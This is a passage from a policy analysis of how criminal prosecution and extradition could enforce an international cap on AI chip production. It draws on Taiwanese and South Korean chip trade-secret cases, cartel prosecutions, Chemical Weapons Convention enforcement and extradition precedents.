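Prison terms and bans deter people only if they expect a court to impose them. Taiwan and South Korea employ most of the people who could run undeclared production, but neither has a production cap, so exceeding one is not a crime there. Courts in both places have, however, tried many people for stealing chip technology. Courts in several countries have also sentenced price-fixers and suppliers of chemical weapons programmes, whose cases raise some of the same problems.

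### Technology theft in Taiwan

Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential technical information, which he photographed. He wanted to help his new employer's etching machines qualify for mass production of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025.

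In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, Wu to three and Ko to two, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for 14, nine and seven years when they first charged the three men. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, received six years. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Wu and Ko had not appealed, so the sentences became final less than 13 months after TSMC's complaint. By comparison, the Braunschweig court reached a first verdict almost ten years after Volkswagen's software was exposed.

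The main charges came under Taiwan's National Security Act, which legislators amended in 2022 to protect "national core critical technologies". The law firm Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act* explains that anyone who acquires, uses, copies, discloses or conceals trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign power, or for use abroad, can go to prison for up to 12 years. The maximum fine is NT$100 million (about $3 million), but if the offender's profit exceeds that amount, a court can impose a fine of up to ten times the profit. Attempts are also crimes, and a company can be fined for what its employees do in the course of their work.

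According to the Taipei Times (2023), prosecutor Liu Yi-chun had warned that the amendments would make convictions harder, because prosecutors must prove both that the information was a trade secret and that it concerned a core technology. The TSMC case shows that prosecutors can prove both, at least when the victim is a large company that helps identify its own secrets.

The court was much more lenient with Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee who deleted Chen's photographs of TSMC's secrets. When the files unexpectedly reappeared, she told her employer, which informed investigators. She received a suspended ten-month sentence and had to pay NT$1 million, and her appeal was still pending in July (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). Like Censullo's home detention in the DRAM case, her sentence suggests that courts may be lenient with people who only hide records, although her confession probably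 helped.

The court fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million) but suspended the fine on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Such a sum would hardly affect a large equipment company, so most of the deterrence in this case came from the prison terms.

Ko's sentence was two years, just enough to deter the engineer in the invented example. At the same overall risk of 0.08, Wu's three years would give an expected cost of $240,000, well above the $150,000 the engineer would lose by refusing.

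### Technology theft in South Korea

South Korean courts used to imprison very few people for leaking technology. Of 81 first-instance trials under the country's industrial technology law between 2017 and 2021, five (6.2%) ended in an unsuspended prison term, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%*. Judges suspended the sentence in 39.5% of cases and acquitted in 34.6%, more than eleven times the acquittal rate for criminal cases in general.

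In a broader count of 445 technology-leak cases sentenced between 2019 and 2022, 47 led to prison. The Asia Business Daily's *Revision of Sentencing Guidelines for "Technology Leakage Crimes"* adds that the average sentence for leaking trade secrets abroad was only 14.9 months in 2022, against a maximum of 15 years. If the hypothetical engineer faced the same odds once inspectors had discovered the extra chips, and a year in prison is valued at $1 million, the expected cost of prison would be 0.106 × 14.9 ÷ 12 × $1 million, or about $132,000. With a detection probability of 0.2, it falls to about $26,000, so a maximum of 15 years would not have deterred this engineer.

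An official at South Korea's industry ministry blamed sentencing guidelines far below the legal maximum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Most Technology Leaks Result in Suspended Sentences*. The official attributed the acquittals to the need to prove the defendant's purpose, the strictest fault standard a legislature might choose for undeclared production. South Korea has since changed the law so that proving knowledge is enough.

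South Korea also changed its sentencing guidelines in 2024. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the new guidelines set a standard range of three to seven years for leaking state-designated technology abroad, with a maximum of 18 years for the worst cases, and advise judges not to suspend sentences.

The best-known recent defendant is a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim. He founded a company in China to develop machines that deposit very thin layers of material on wafers, and sent confidential designs to a server his accomplices could use. Some of his recruits signed contracts with a front company or worked under English aliases. A court sentenced him to seven years in February 2025, and an appeal court reduced this to six.

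In January 2026 the Supreme Court sent Kim's case back for retrial. It ruled that each step in a coordinated theft is a separate crime, so members of a conspiracy can be guilty of passing secrets to one another as well as of using them, according to Moon (2026) in *Supreme Court raises criminal stakes in Samsung chip tech leak*. Prosecutors then asked for 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*, but the retrial added only four months to his sentence. The court also upheld his acquittal on some of the industrial technology charges, according to 羅 (2026) in *三星前主管洩密中國！更審「刑期加重」改判6年 國家機密製程外流*. His sentence of six years and four months, mainly for trade-secret offences under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, is now final, according to 세계일보's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각*.

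Another former Samsung employee, Jeon, received about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. The Seoul High Court reduced Jeon's sentence from seven years to five because Jeon had not worked directly on chip development and had given evidence in another case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Prosecutors would need similar sentence reductions to get a planner to testify against a head of operations.

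The table compares these cases with others in the two countries. Further details come from TIPLO's *Former Nanya engineer sentenced to 22 months in prison* (2024) and from three Asia Business Daily reports, *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*, *Samsung Electronics Former Researcher Sentenced to Probation* and *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*.

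| Defendant | Country | First sentence | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, former TSMC engineer | Taiwan | 10 years | Upheld, final |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | Taiwan | 6 years | Upheld, final |
| Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineers | Taiwan | 3 years and 2 years | Final without appeal |
| Lee, former engineer at the memory maker Nanya | Taiwan | 22 months | Upheld, final |
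| Kim, former Samsung department head | South Korea | 7 years | 6 years 4 months, final |
| Jeon, former Samsung employee | South Korea | 7 years | 5 years on appeal |
| Kim, former SK hynix employee | South Korea | Prison | 18 months on appeal |
| Shin, vice-president of an equipment company | South Korea | 1 year | First-instance result |
| Lee, former Samsung senior researcher | South Korea | 3 years, suspended | First-instance result |

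Seniority has not always protected people who turn against their company. In October 2026, an appeals court again gave a prison sentence to the former head of Samsung's patent centre, a vice-president who had used leaked documents to sue Samsung (백, 2026, *삼성전자 기밀 유출해 특허소송 제기한 前 삼성 부사장, 2심도 징역형*).

These cases show that courts in both countries will send engineers and managers to prison for years, including people who were not involved in violence and had no previous record that the courts mentioned. They don't show how often South Korean courts now imprison people, because newspapers are more likely to report a long sentence than a fine or an acquittal.

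### When the chipmaker would benefit

Nearly all these defendants harmed a chipmaker that their country depends on, whereas undeclared production would enrich such a company. South Korea's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, as translated by the American research centre CSET, lists strengthening the competitiveness of Korean industries among its purposes. A judge who applies this law severely is protecting Samsung, but to punish a Samsung executive for making undeclared chips, the judge would have to put an international agreement ahead of the company's sales.

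The public might also react differently to undeclared chip production than to technology leaks. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reports in its headline that 90% of South Koreans want tougher punishment for leaks, and it puts the damage from the leak to CXMT at tens of trillions of won. Undeclared chips would instead bring money and jobs into the country, and few voters would see themselves as victims.

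Evidence would also be harder to obtain if TSMC itself had exceeded a production cap, because its legal and security departments would be working for the defence. In the theft case, TSMC discovered the theft, reported it and could explain to the court why the information was secret.

A case against United Microelectronics Corp (UMC), another Taiwanese chipmaker, comes closer to undeclared production because the company stood to gain. Two engineers, Ho Chien-ting and Wang Yung-ming, left the American company Micron for UMC and used Micron's memory-chip secrets there. Wang passed design parameters to a UMC executive, Rong Le-tien. In June 2020 a court in Taichung sentenced the three to prison terms of four and a half to six and a half years and fined UMC NT$100 million (Taipei Times, 2020).

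The appeal court overturned these sentences in January 2022. It acquitted Rong, the most senior of the three, and gave the two engineers suspended terms of one year and six months, with fines of NT$1 million each and community service, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). Nobody served the prison terms. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the court also cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million, which the company would not have to pay if it obeyed the law for two years.

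Several facts other than favouritism toward a local company could explain the court's leniency. UMC had settled with Micron, which dropped its complaint and did not oppose leniency. Ho and Wang had pleaded guilty, and the offences predated the 2022 amendments to the National Security Act. Still, the case suggests that a sentence could be reduced when the company can compensate the victim. A monitoring body that agreed to drop its complaint in return for money would weaken the threat of punishment for individuals in the same way.

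South Korean courts have imprisoned the heads of both groups that own the country's large memory makers. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, was sentenced to four years in 2013 for embezzling company funds. Lee Jae-yong, who leads Samsung, served about a year and a half in all for bribery. The government pardoned Chey in 2015 and Lee in 2022, citing the economy both times. An executive who expects a pardon will be less deterred by a prison sentence. A law on undeclared production could not easily prevent such pardons, because the power to grant them belongs to the president.

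Laws against technology theft could even discourage people from exposing undeclared production. In a case about chip sales data that reached a Chinese competitor, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that information can be a trade secret even if most employees can see it on the company network (김, 2026, *반도체 영업자료 중국 경쟁사에 유출… 대법원, 일부 무죄도 유죄로 판단*). Production figures might also qualify, so a planner who gave them to a foreign inspector could plausibly fear being charged with leaking secrets abroad. The MIRI draft's protection for whistleblowers would help only if national law clearly exempted them from these offences.

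### Prison terms for price-fixers

Price-fixers, unlike people who steal technology, usually break the law to benefit their employer. Several countries adopted long maximum prison sentences for price-fixing, partly on the American model, but their courts have seldom imprisoned anyone for it.

| Country | Maximum prison term for cartel conduct | What courts have usually done |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 years | Imprisoned three men in 2008, suspended later sentences |
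| Australia | 10 years | Suspended sentences, or had offenders serve them in the community |
| Japan | 5 years | Suspended prison terms |
| South Korea | 3 years | Imposed fines or suspended prison terms |
| Germany | 5 years, for rigging bids only | Imposed fines or suspended prison terms |

Even the British exception depended heavily on the United States. The three men had fixed the price of marine hose, which carries oil between tankers and storage facilities. After their arrest in Texas, they signed plea agreements that let them return to Britain, plead guilty and serve their time there. If a British court gave any of them less than the agreed American term, he would have to serve the difference in the United States. The Court of Appeal eventually reduced their sentences to 30, 24 and 20 months, the terms in the American agreements, and expressed misgivings about whether it might otherwise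 have gone lower.

Suspended sentences explain much of the gap between the maximum sentence and the time served. A Japanese judge can suspend a term of up to three years if the defendant has no recent prison record, and most executives have none. In 2021, a Tokyo court sentenced managers from two construction companies to 18 months each for rigging bids for a magnetic-levitation railway, and suspended both terms. A manager with a suspended sentence still has a criminal record and may lose his job, but he stays free, and the threat of losing that freedom was much of the theoretical case for prison.

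A legislature could limit suspended sentences by setting a minimum sentence too long for judges to suspend. But a planner who relabelled one batch under pressure would then face the same minimum as the head of operations who ordered a year of extra output, and judges might acquit minor offenders to spare them. South Korea's guidelines for technology theft seem a better model. They discourage suspension but let judges explain why a case is exceptional.

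Many cases never reach a judge. Prosecutors in Japan and South Korea generally cannot charge anyone with a cartel offence until the competition authority refers the case to them. The authority may prefer to fine the company, which is quicker and requires less proof, and it may need cooperation from the managers a prosecutor would charge. Australian prosecutors brought a large case against banks and their executives over a share sale, but withdrew the last charges in 2022 after years of argument about the evidence.

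The body monitoring a production cap would face the same choice. If only that body could refer cases to prosecutors, it might give up charges against individuals in exchange for better access to the fab. Allowing prosecutors to act on their own, or requiring the body to refer every deliberate false declaration, would reduce this risk but could also make the company less willing to admit mistakes.

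Public attitudes affect juries and judges. In legal scholar Andreas Stephan's 2007 British survey, most respondents thought price-fixing was harmful, but only about one in ten wanted to imprison those responsible. In 2015 a London jury acquitted two directors accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, although a third man had admitted the cartel offence. The law that applied to their conduct required proof of dishonesty, and the two directors denied acting dishonestly. Parliament had removed that requirement before the trial, but only for conduct from April 2014 onwards.

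An executive charged over undeclared chips could make a similar appeal to a jury or a sympathetic judge by arguing that the company had sold useful products to willing customers. False records would make this argument much weaker. In Germany, most price-fixing is an administrative offence, for which individuals can only be fined, but the Braunschweig court imposed unsuspended prison terms on two former Volkswagen managers for fraud. A law that treated undeclared production mainly as lying to inspectors would therefore probably lead to more prison sentences than one that treated it as an economic offence.

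### How a treaty can require criminal laws

A treaty normally binds governments and lets them decide how to make their citizens comply. But Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, requires each member to enact "penal legislation" that forbids people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the member itself to do. The member must also apply these laws to its nationals when they act abroad.

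The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. Each member country's parliament makes violations a crime and sets the penalty. A national authority collects declarations from chemical companies and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while ordinary prosecutors and courts handle violations. Members must also tell the organisation what laws they have passed and help one another with investigations.

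Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention prescribes no minimum penalty and cannot make a prosecutor bring a case. Some member states took many years to pass the necessary laws, and others have only partial ones.

An equivalent article for AI chips could require each member to make it a crime to knowingly exceed its share of the production cap or to falsify a declaration. It would fill most of the gap in the MIRI draft, whose clause on domestic punishment covers only restricted research. The provision on nationals abroad would be particularly useful where companies have fabs in several countries. A Taiwanese manager who ran undeclared production at TSMC's plant in Arizona, Japan or Germany would remain liable under Taiwanese law after returning home.

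The analogy to chemical weapons is weaker when it comes to how wrong the conduct seems. Almost everyone regards making nerve gas as wrong, but making AI chips is ordinary business until a company exceeds its quota, and a chip made over the quota is no more dangerous than one made within it. Courts might therefore be reluctant to impose chemical-weapons penalties for breaching what looks like a trade quota, unless they accepted the reasons for the cap.

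### What courts did with chemical weapons suppliers

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq well over a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in ink and textiles, but Iraq made mustard gas from it and dropped the gas on Iranian and Kurdish towns. Van Anraat lived in Iraq for years and returned to the Netherlands only when the Iraqi government fell in 2003.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half because the case had taken too long. The judges found that he knew what the chemical was for. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the Iraqi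 leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

Van Anraat's case shows that a court can impose a very long sentence on a businessman from its own country for a profitable sale. But he was a lone trader whose product had helped kill thousands of people, and the regime that bought it had fallen. A chip executive would probably come to trial before anyone could identify a victim, and while their company was still one of the country's largest exporters.

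The managers of the West German chemical company Imhausen-Chemie are a closer match because they committed the offence through an established business. They helped Libya build a poison-gas factory at Rabta and disguised the project with paperwork for another plant. The West German government at first played down American warnings. After newspapers exposed the company's role, prosecutors pursued the case, and in 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced managing director Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison. Other managers later received lighter sentences.

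The American pressure and the press coverage seem to have mattered a great deal. A government that has told its allies a company is innocent may be reluctant to see its own courts find otherwise. Independent inspectors who publish their findings would make that claim harder to maintain.

None of these convictions depended on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not yet exist when the suppliers acted. Dutch prosecutors used the law on war crimes, and the German court relied on export controls and tax evasion. Even since the Convention came into force, prosecutors have often preferred to charge other offences. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies and two of their managers of exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The chemicals included isopropanol, which can be used to make sarin. The charges concerned false customs declarations, and the managers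 received suspended terms of four and twelve months.

The best-known conviction under a law implementing the Convention arose from a personal dispute, not a weapons programme. Carol Anne Bond, an American, spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn. Prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 implementing statute, and she received six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the statute to cover such a local crime.

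A statute on AI chips should therefore define precisely which chips and conduct it covers. Defendants in technology-theft cases already exploit unclear definitions. In a South Korean case about polishing wafers, the defendants argued on appeal that the leaked material was not core technology, according to The Asia Business Daily. A chipmaker would presumably argue that a disputed product was a games processor, not an AI chip.

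If an AI chip law proved hard to use, prosecutors could turn to other offences. A listed company that sold $300 million of undeclared chips would have to record the revenue, where inspectors could see it, or hide it from its shareholders and the tax authorities. In Taiwan, an executive who hid it would risk the standard penalty for falsifying a listed company's accounts, three to ten years in prison, whether or not Taiwan had adopted a production cap. But an accounting charge would be harder to bring if the company recorded the revenue accurately but under another product name.

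### China

Chinese courts would almost certainly punish a chip executive severely if the leadership wanted it. In 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for corruption. Such sentences usually become life imprisonment. Chinese courts convict well over 99% of criminal defendants, so whether an executive is convicted depends almost entirely on whether the authorities decide to prosecute.

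Zhao's offences cost the state money, whereas undeclared chips could serve its aims, since China has spent heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. If officials had ordered or tolerated the extra output, prosecutors answerable to the Communist Party would have no reason to bring a case. An executive who knew this would fear refusing the order more than obeying it, whatever the maximum sentence.

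The CXMT case gives a small indication of how such prosecutions might work. Jeon, who had been convicted and was asking for a lighter sentence, told a South Korean court that CXMT's former chief executive had demanded Samsung's process recipes from Korean employees and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. If this is true, Korean courts could reach the employees who were threatened, but the executive who threatened them worked in a country with little interest in prosecuting him.

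China's interests could also favour prosecution. Under the MIRI draft, it would be one of the two founding members, and a cap would restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones. If a privately run fab exceeded its quota for profit and put that bargain at risk, Beijing might prosecute its managers to deter others, and could do so faster than most democracies. Outsiders would have to judge whether the defendants had given the orders or were scapegoats for officials who had.

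For this reason, a Chinese conviction alone would be weak evidence that China was enforcing the cap. Evidence that the undeclared chips had been found, counted and placed under monitoring would be more informative. Other members could also ask to see the production records used at trial, although a Chinese court might classify them as state secrets.

### A statute for Taiwan

Taiwan is the most important case because of TSMC. Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and cannot join most treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty article that required members to pass criminal laws would therefore not bind it.

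Taiwan could adopt a treaty's production cap as domestic law even if other governments did not recognise it as a party. Its courts would then apply an ordinary Taiwanese statute. Taiwan did the same in 2009, when its legislature passed an act giving the two main UN human rights covenants domestic legal force, although the United Nations would not accept its ratification.

Taiwan's National Security Act is a possible starting point. According to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a legal guide for investors, the Act's definition of core technologies includes those regulated to comply with international conventions. The government could perhaps use this provision to place AI chip manufacturing under special protection. But the Act's offences concern trade secrets, and TSMC would not infringe anyone's secrets by using its own process to make too many chips. The legislature would still need to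 create a new offence.

That offence could borrow the National Security Act's existing rule that a company is liable for its employees' violations, so that prosecutors could seek a fine from TSMC as well as prison terms for the people responsible. It could also be tried in a specialised court, since the TSMC case shows that such a court can handle complicated evidence about chip production quickly.

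The statute would have to cover conduct abroad explicitly. Taiwan's Criminal Code generally applies to citizens' offences overseas only if the minimum penalty is at least three years in prison. A lower minimum would be more suitable for junior staff, but without an explicit provision it would exclude Taiwanese engineers working at TSMC's foreign fabs. Someone in Hsinchu who scheduled the wafers for those fabs would probably be covered anyway, because part of the offence would have happened in Taiwan.

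The harder question is whether Taiwan's government would want to use such a law. A government fund owns about 6% of TSMC and would share in the profits from undeclared chips. Many Taiwanese also see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection against a Chinese attack, so prosecuting its executives could seem to endanger national security. But Taiwan relies on American support, and its government would risk that support by ignoring evidence of cheating if Washington was committed to the cap.

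These pressures would probably affect senior executives more than engineers. Taiwan could satisfy its allies by convicting a planner and a few process engineers while the executive who gave the order resigned quietly. To make this less likely, the statute could require prosecutors to publish their reasons whenever they charged employees but not the officer who signed the declaration. Foreign governments would then know whether Taiwan had tried to prosecute the people in charge, and could decide whether to seek custody of them.

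## Whether an accused person could be brought before a foreign court

A foreign government that wants custody of someone in Taiwan would normally have to request extradition, the formal surrender of an accused or convicted person from one state to another. Suppose a fab manager in Hsinchu makes 10,000 undeclared chips and sends the monitoring body a false production figure. Taiwan declines to charge her, but US prosecutors want to. Their request would have to meet several conditions, and failing any one of them could prevent her extradition.

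### How an extradition works

American prosecutors would first need a US law that covers what the accused did in Taiwan. A state normally punishes crimes on its own territory, and often crimes its citizens commit abroad. The United States also prosecutes some foreign conduct for its effects at home. It could try AU Optronics executives over meetings in Taiwan because those meetings raised the price of panels that Americans bought. A chip sent secretly from Hsinchu to a data centre in Malaysia has no American buyer, so Congress would probably have to rely on another connection, such as the chip's American design or a false declaration sent to inspectors in the United States.

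Most states also expect a treaty with the country requesting extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Taiwan's Extradition Act allows extradition without a treaty, but Taiwan is not obliged to agree.

Under the rule of dual criminality, a state surrenders people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Courts generally look at what the person did, whatever each country calls the offence. If Taiwan had not adopted the production cap, running the extra wafers would fail this test. Falsifying the records might pass, because Taiwan already punishes false business records. A Canadian judge applied similar reasoning to Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, whom Canadian police arrested in 2018 at American request. The charges arose from US sanctions on Iran that Canada did not have, but the judge held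 that lying to a bank about Huawei's business in Iran would be fraud in Canada too.

A court in the requested country checks whether the request meets these conditions. It does not decide guilt, though some courts examine the evidence. In 2004 the Tokyo High Court refused to surrender Takashi Okamoto, a scientist whom US prosecutors accused of stealing research material from an American clinic. The American charge required that he had meant to benefit his Japanese research institute, and the court saw too little reason to suspect this. Even if the court approves a request, the government can usually refuse it.

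### Citizens and foreigners in six countries

Many countries refuse to surrender their own citizens, or do so only on conditions. The table gives the rule that would apply to an American request.

| Country | Extradition treaty with the US | Surrender of its own citizens | Legal source | Who decides last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No | Forbidden | Extradition Act, Article 4 | President |
| South Korea | Yes | Allowed, but the state may refuse | Extradition Act, Article 9 | Justice minister |
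| Japan | Yes | Allowed, but the state may refuse | US–Japan treaty, Article V | Justice minister |
| Netherlands | Yes | Allowed for trial, if the person can serve any prison term at home | Extradition Act, Article 4 | Justice minister |
| Germany | Yes | Forbidden | Basic Law, Article 16 | Federal government |
| China | No | Forbidden | Extradition Law, Article 8 | State Council |

The manager in Hsinchu would therefore be safe from extradition as long as she was a Taiwanese citizen and stayed in Taiwan. A Chinese manager in China would be just as safe. In South Korea and Japan, extradition would depend on the court and the minister. A Dutch manager could be tried in the United States and then serve a prison sentence in the Netherlands.

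Whether a manager can be extradited could depend more on her nationality than on where she works. Germany could not extradite a German fab manager to the United States, but it could extradite a Taiwanese colleague at the same fab if the conduct was also a crime in Germany.

Asian governments do extradite people to the United States. In 2024, for example, South Korea handed over a Russian accused of running a ransomware operation. They seem much less willing to extradite their own citizens. In 2020 the Seoul High Court refused to extradite Son Jong-woo, a South Korean who had run a large website selling videos of child abuse, partly because Korean investigators might still need him. A court that refuses extradition for a crime that serious could certainly refuse it for a Samsung manager. In November 2026 US authorities gained custody of a Singaporean, Zhi Ge, according to The Straits Times'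 *Singaporean extradited to face US charges over global insider trading scheme* (2026). But he is accused of insider trading, and his nationality alone does not establish which state surrendered him. No Asian state appears to have surrendered one of its own executives on a cartel charge.

### The cartel cases

Dual criminality is often an obstacle in cartel cases because most countries do not treat price-fixing as seriously as the United States does. Donald Baker, a former head of the Antitrust Division, writes in *Why Is the United States So Different* (2011) that Americans see price-fixing as a kind of theft, while European politicians and voters have tended to see it as a regulatory problem that calls for fines on companies.

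The British courts considered this obstacle in the case of Ian Norris, the former chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British maker of carbon products. In 2004 a US grand jury charged him with one count of price-fixing and three of obstructing the investigation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that he could not be extradited for price-fixing because it had not been a crime in England at the time, but it left the obstruction charges in place. According to WilmerHale's *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008), destroying documents may be grounds for extradition even where the underlying offence could not be prosecuted.

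Norris then argued that extradition would violate his right to family life. He was 67 and in poor health, and his wife's psychiatric condition would prevent her from travelling to support him. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Norris (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2010), holding that the consequences for a family must be exceptionally serious to outweigh the public interest in extradition. It added that whether the accused could be tried at home would rarely matter. Parliament has since changed the law so that a British judge can block an extradition if much of the conduct took place in the United Kingdom and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice.

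A jury in Philadelphia convicted Norris of conspiring to obstruct justice and acquitted him of the other two charges. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former CEO of the Morgan Crucible Co. Sentenced to Serve 18 Months*, he had given employees a false script for when investigators questioned them and set up a group to find and destroy documents. Three of his subordinates also served time for obstruction.

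The Norris case gives a foreign prosecutor another reason to charge people with lying about undeclared chip production as well as with the production itself. A manager who coached her planners to describe undeclared wafers as test wafers would be doing much the same as Norris did. But Norris deceived a criminal investigation that was already under way, and a court might not treat a routine false declaration to a treaty body as the same kind of offence.

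Romano Pisciotti, an Italian, was the first European extradited to the United States for cartel conduct alone. He had managed the oil and gas business of a company in the marine hose cartel. McDermott Will & Schulte's *CJEU to Rule on Extradition of EU Citizens in Criminal Antitrust Proceedings* (2016) recounts that a US court kept his 2010 indictment secret while Interpol circulated a Red Notice, a request for police worldwide to find and detain him. German police arrested him at Frankfurt airport in June 2013, on his way home from Nigeria. A Frankfurt court found that the request satisfied dual criminality, probably because the charge included bid-rigging, which is also a crime in Germany.

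Germany would not have extradited one of its own citizens, so Pisciotti, an Italian, sued it for discrimination and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-191/16 Romano Pisciotti v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2018) allows a member state to protect only its own citizens from extradition, provided it first gives the accused person's home member state a chance to claim them under a European arrest warrant. Italy knew about Pisciotti's case but did not issue one. If Germany arrested a Dutch engineer over undeclared chips, it would have to give the Netherlands the same chance, but a Taiwanese or South Korean engineer would not have this protection.

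Maria Ullings, a Dutch citizen, sold air freight for the airline Martinair. US prosecutors charged her in September 2010 with fixing fuel surcharges, but she avoided arrest until July 2019, when Italian police arrested her on a visit to Sicily. She fought extradition in the Palermo appeal court, lost, and gave up a further appeal. The US Department of Justice's *Extradited Former Air Cargo Executive Pleads Guilty* reports her sentence as 14 months and a $20,000 fine. She might have remained free if she had stayed in the Netherlands, where price-fixing leads to administrative fines, because an American extradition request would probably have failed the dual criminality requirement.

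A few weeks after Ullings arrived in Atlanta, Germany extradited Eun Soo Kim, a South Korean who had sold car instrument panels. Police had arrested him in Frankfurt after nearly five years as a fugitive, and he then agreed to be extradited, according to Geagan (2020) in *DOJ Continues to Focus on Extradition and Prosecution of Individuals*.

| Person | Citizenship | Surrendered by | Time from US charge to arrival in the US | Sentence |
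|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Norris | British | United Kingdom | 5 to 6 years | 18 months (obstruction) |
| Romano Pisciotti | Italian | Germany | 3 years 8 months | 24 months |
| Maria Ullings | Dutch | Italy | 9 years 4 months | 14 months |
| Eun Soo Kim | South Korean | Germany | About 5 years | 9 months |

Of the four, only Norris was surrendered by his own country. The other three were caught while travelling, and all of them had worked in sales or run a business unit. Such cases are very rare, and Baker warns that occasional prosecutions can look like "random lightning strikes" and deter little. The record is slightly better in the air cargo investigation, where eight of the 21 executives charged had received prison sentences by January 2020, but most of the eight had not been extradited.

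### The container executive arrested in Paris

In the most recent case, a US grand jury secretly charged four Chinese makers of shipping containers and seven of their executives in October 2025. Prosecutors allege that the companies agreed in 2019 to limit how many standard containers each would make. According to Assefi, in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed A. Assefi Delivers Remarks on the Indictment*, they allegedly installed video cameras in one another's factories and made any company that exceeded its quota pay the others. If this is true, the competitors thought cameras and penalties were worth the expense to stop one another from overproducing.

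On 14 April 2026 French police arrested Vick Ma, the marketing director of one of the companies, as he tried to board a flight to Hong Kong. When the court unsealed the charges in May, he was the only one of the seven in custody, according to CBS News' *U.S. accuses Chinese execs, shipping container companies of price fixing during pandemic* (2026).

Intelligence Online's *Bras de fer diplomatique autour d'un dirigeant chinois arrêté à Paris* (2026) reported that by June China was pressing France to stop the extradition of the Chinese executive arrested in Paris. Paris prosecutors have since recommended sending him to the United States. A court is due to consider the case in mid-December, but the French government will have the final say, according to Intelligence Online's *Le parquet de Paris a recommandé l'extradition vers les États-Unis* (2026).

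France has reason to be careful. After Canada arrested Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, China detained two Canadians for almost three years and let them leave only when she went home under an agreement with US prosecutors. A government asked to surrender the head of a Chinese fab would have to expect similar pressure.

### Why executives went to prison voluntarily

Far more foreign executives have gone to American prisons by agreement than by extradition. According to Klawiter (2012), in *Antitrust Criminal Sanctions*, this practice developed after a 1994 case about industrial diamonds collapsed because the Antitrust Division could not reach the defendants and witnesses it needed abroad. The Division then began offering foreign executives who cooperated plea deals with a fine and no prison term, and it settled in advance that their conviction would not bar them from the United States.

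The results could be very unequal. In a cartel over graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, a foreign chief executive paid a fine with his company's money and avoided prison. His American counterpart received 17 months in prison and a $1.25 million fine that he had to pay himself.

From 1999 the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division insisted on prison for foreign executives, starting with a Swiss vitamins executive who accepted four months. By 2012 more than 45 executives from ten countries, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had agreed to serve time in the United States, although many lawyers had expected foreigners to refuse such terms. Their sentences rose from between three and six months in 1999 to about nine months in 2009. They usually served them in minimum-security camps.

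Klawiter, a defence lawyer, gives three reasons why foreign executives agreed to serve sentences in the United States, based on conversations with officials and the executives themselves. First, an executive who served a short sentence could travel to the United States again and resume an international career. Second, he wanted to keep his job, and his employer needed his cooperation for its plea agreement. European and Asian companies often kept convicted executives, whereas most American companies dismissed them. Third, an executive who refused became a fugitive who might be arrested at any border, and his own government might later help the Americans.

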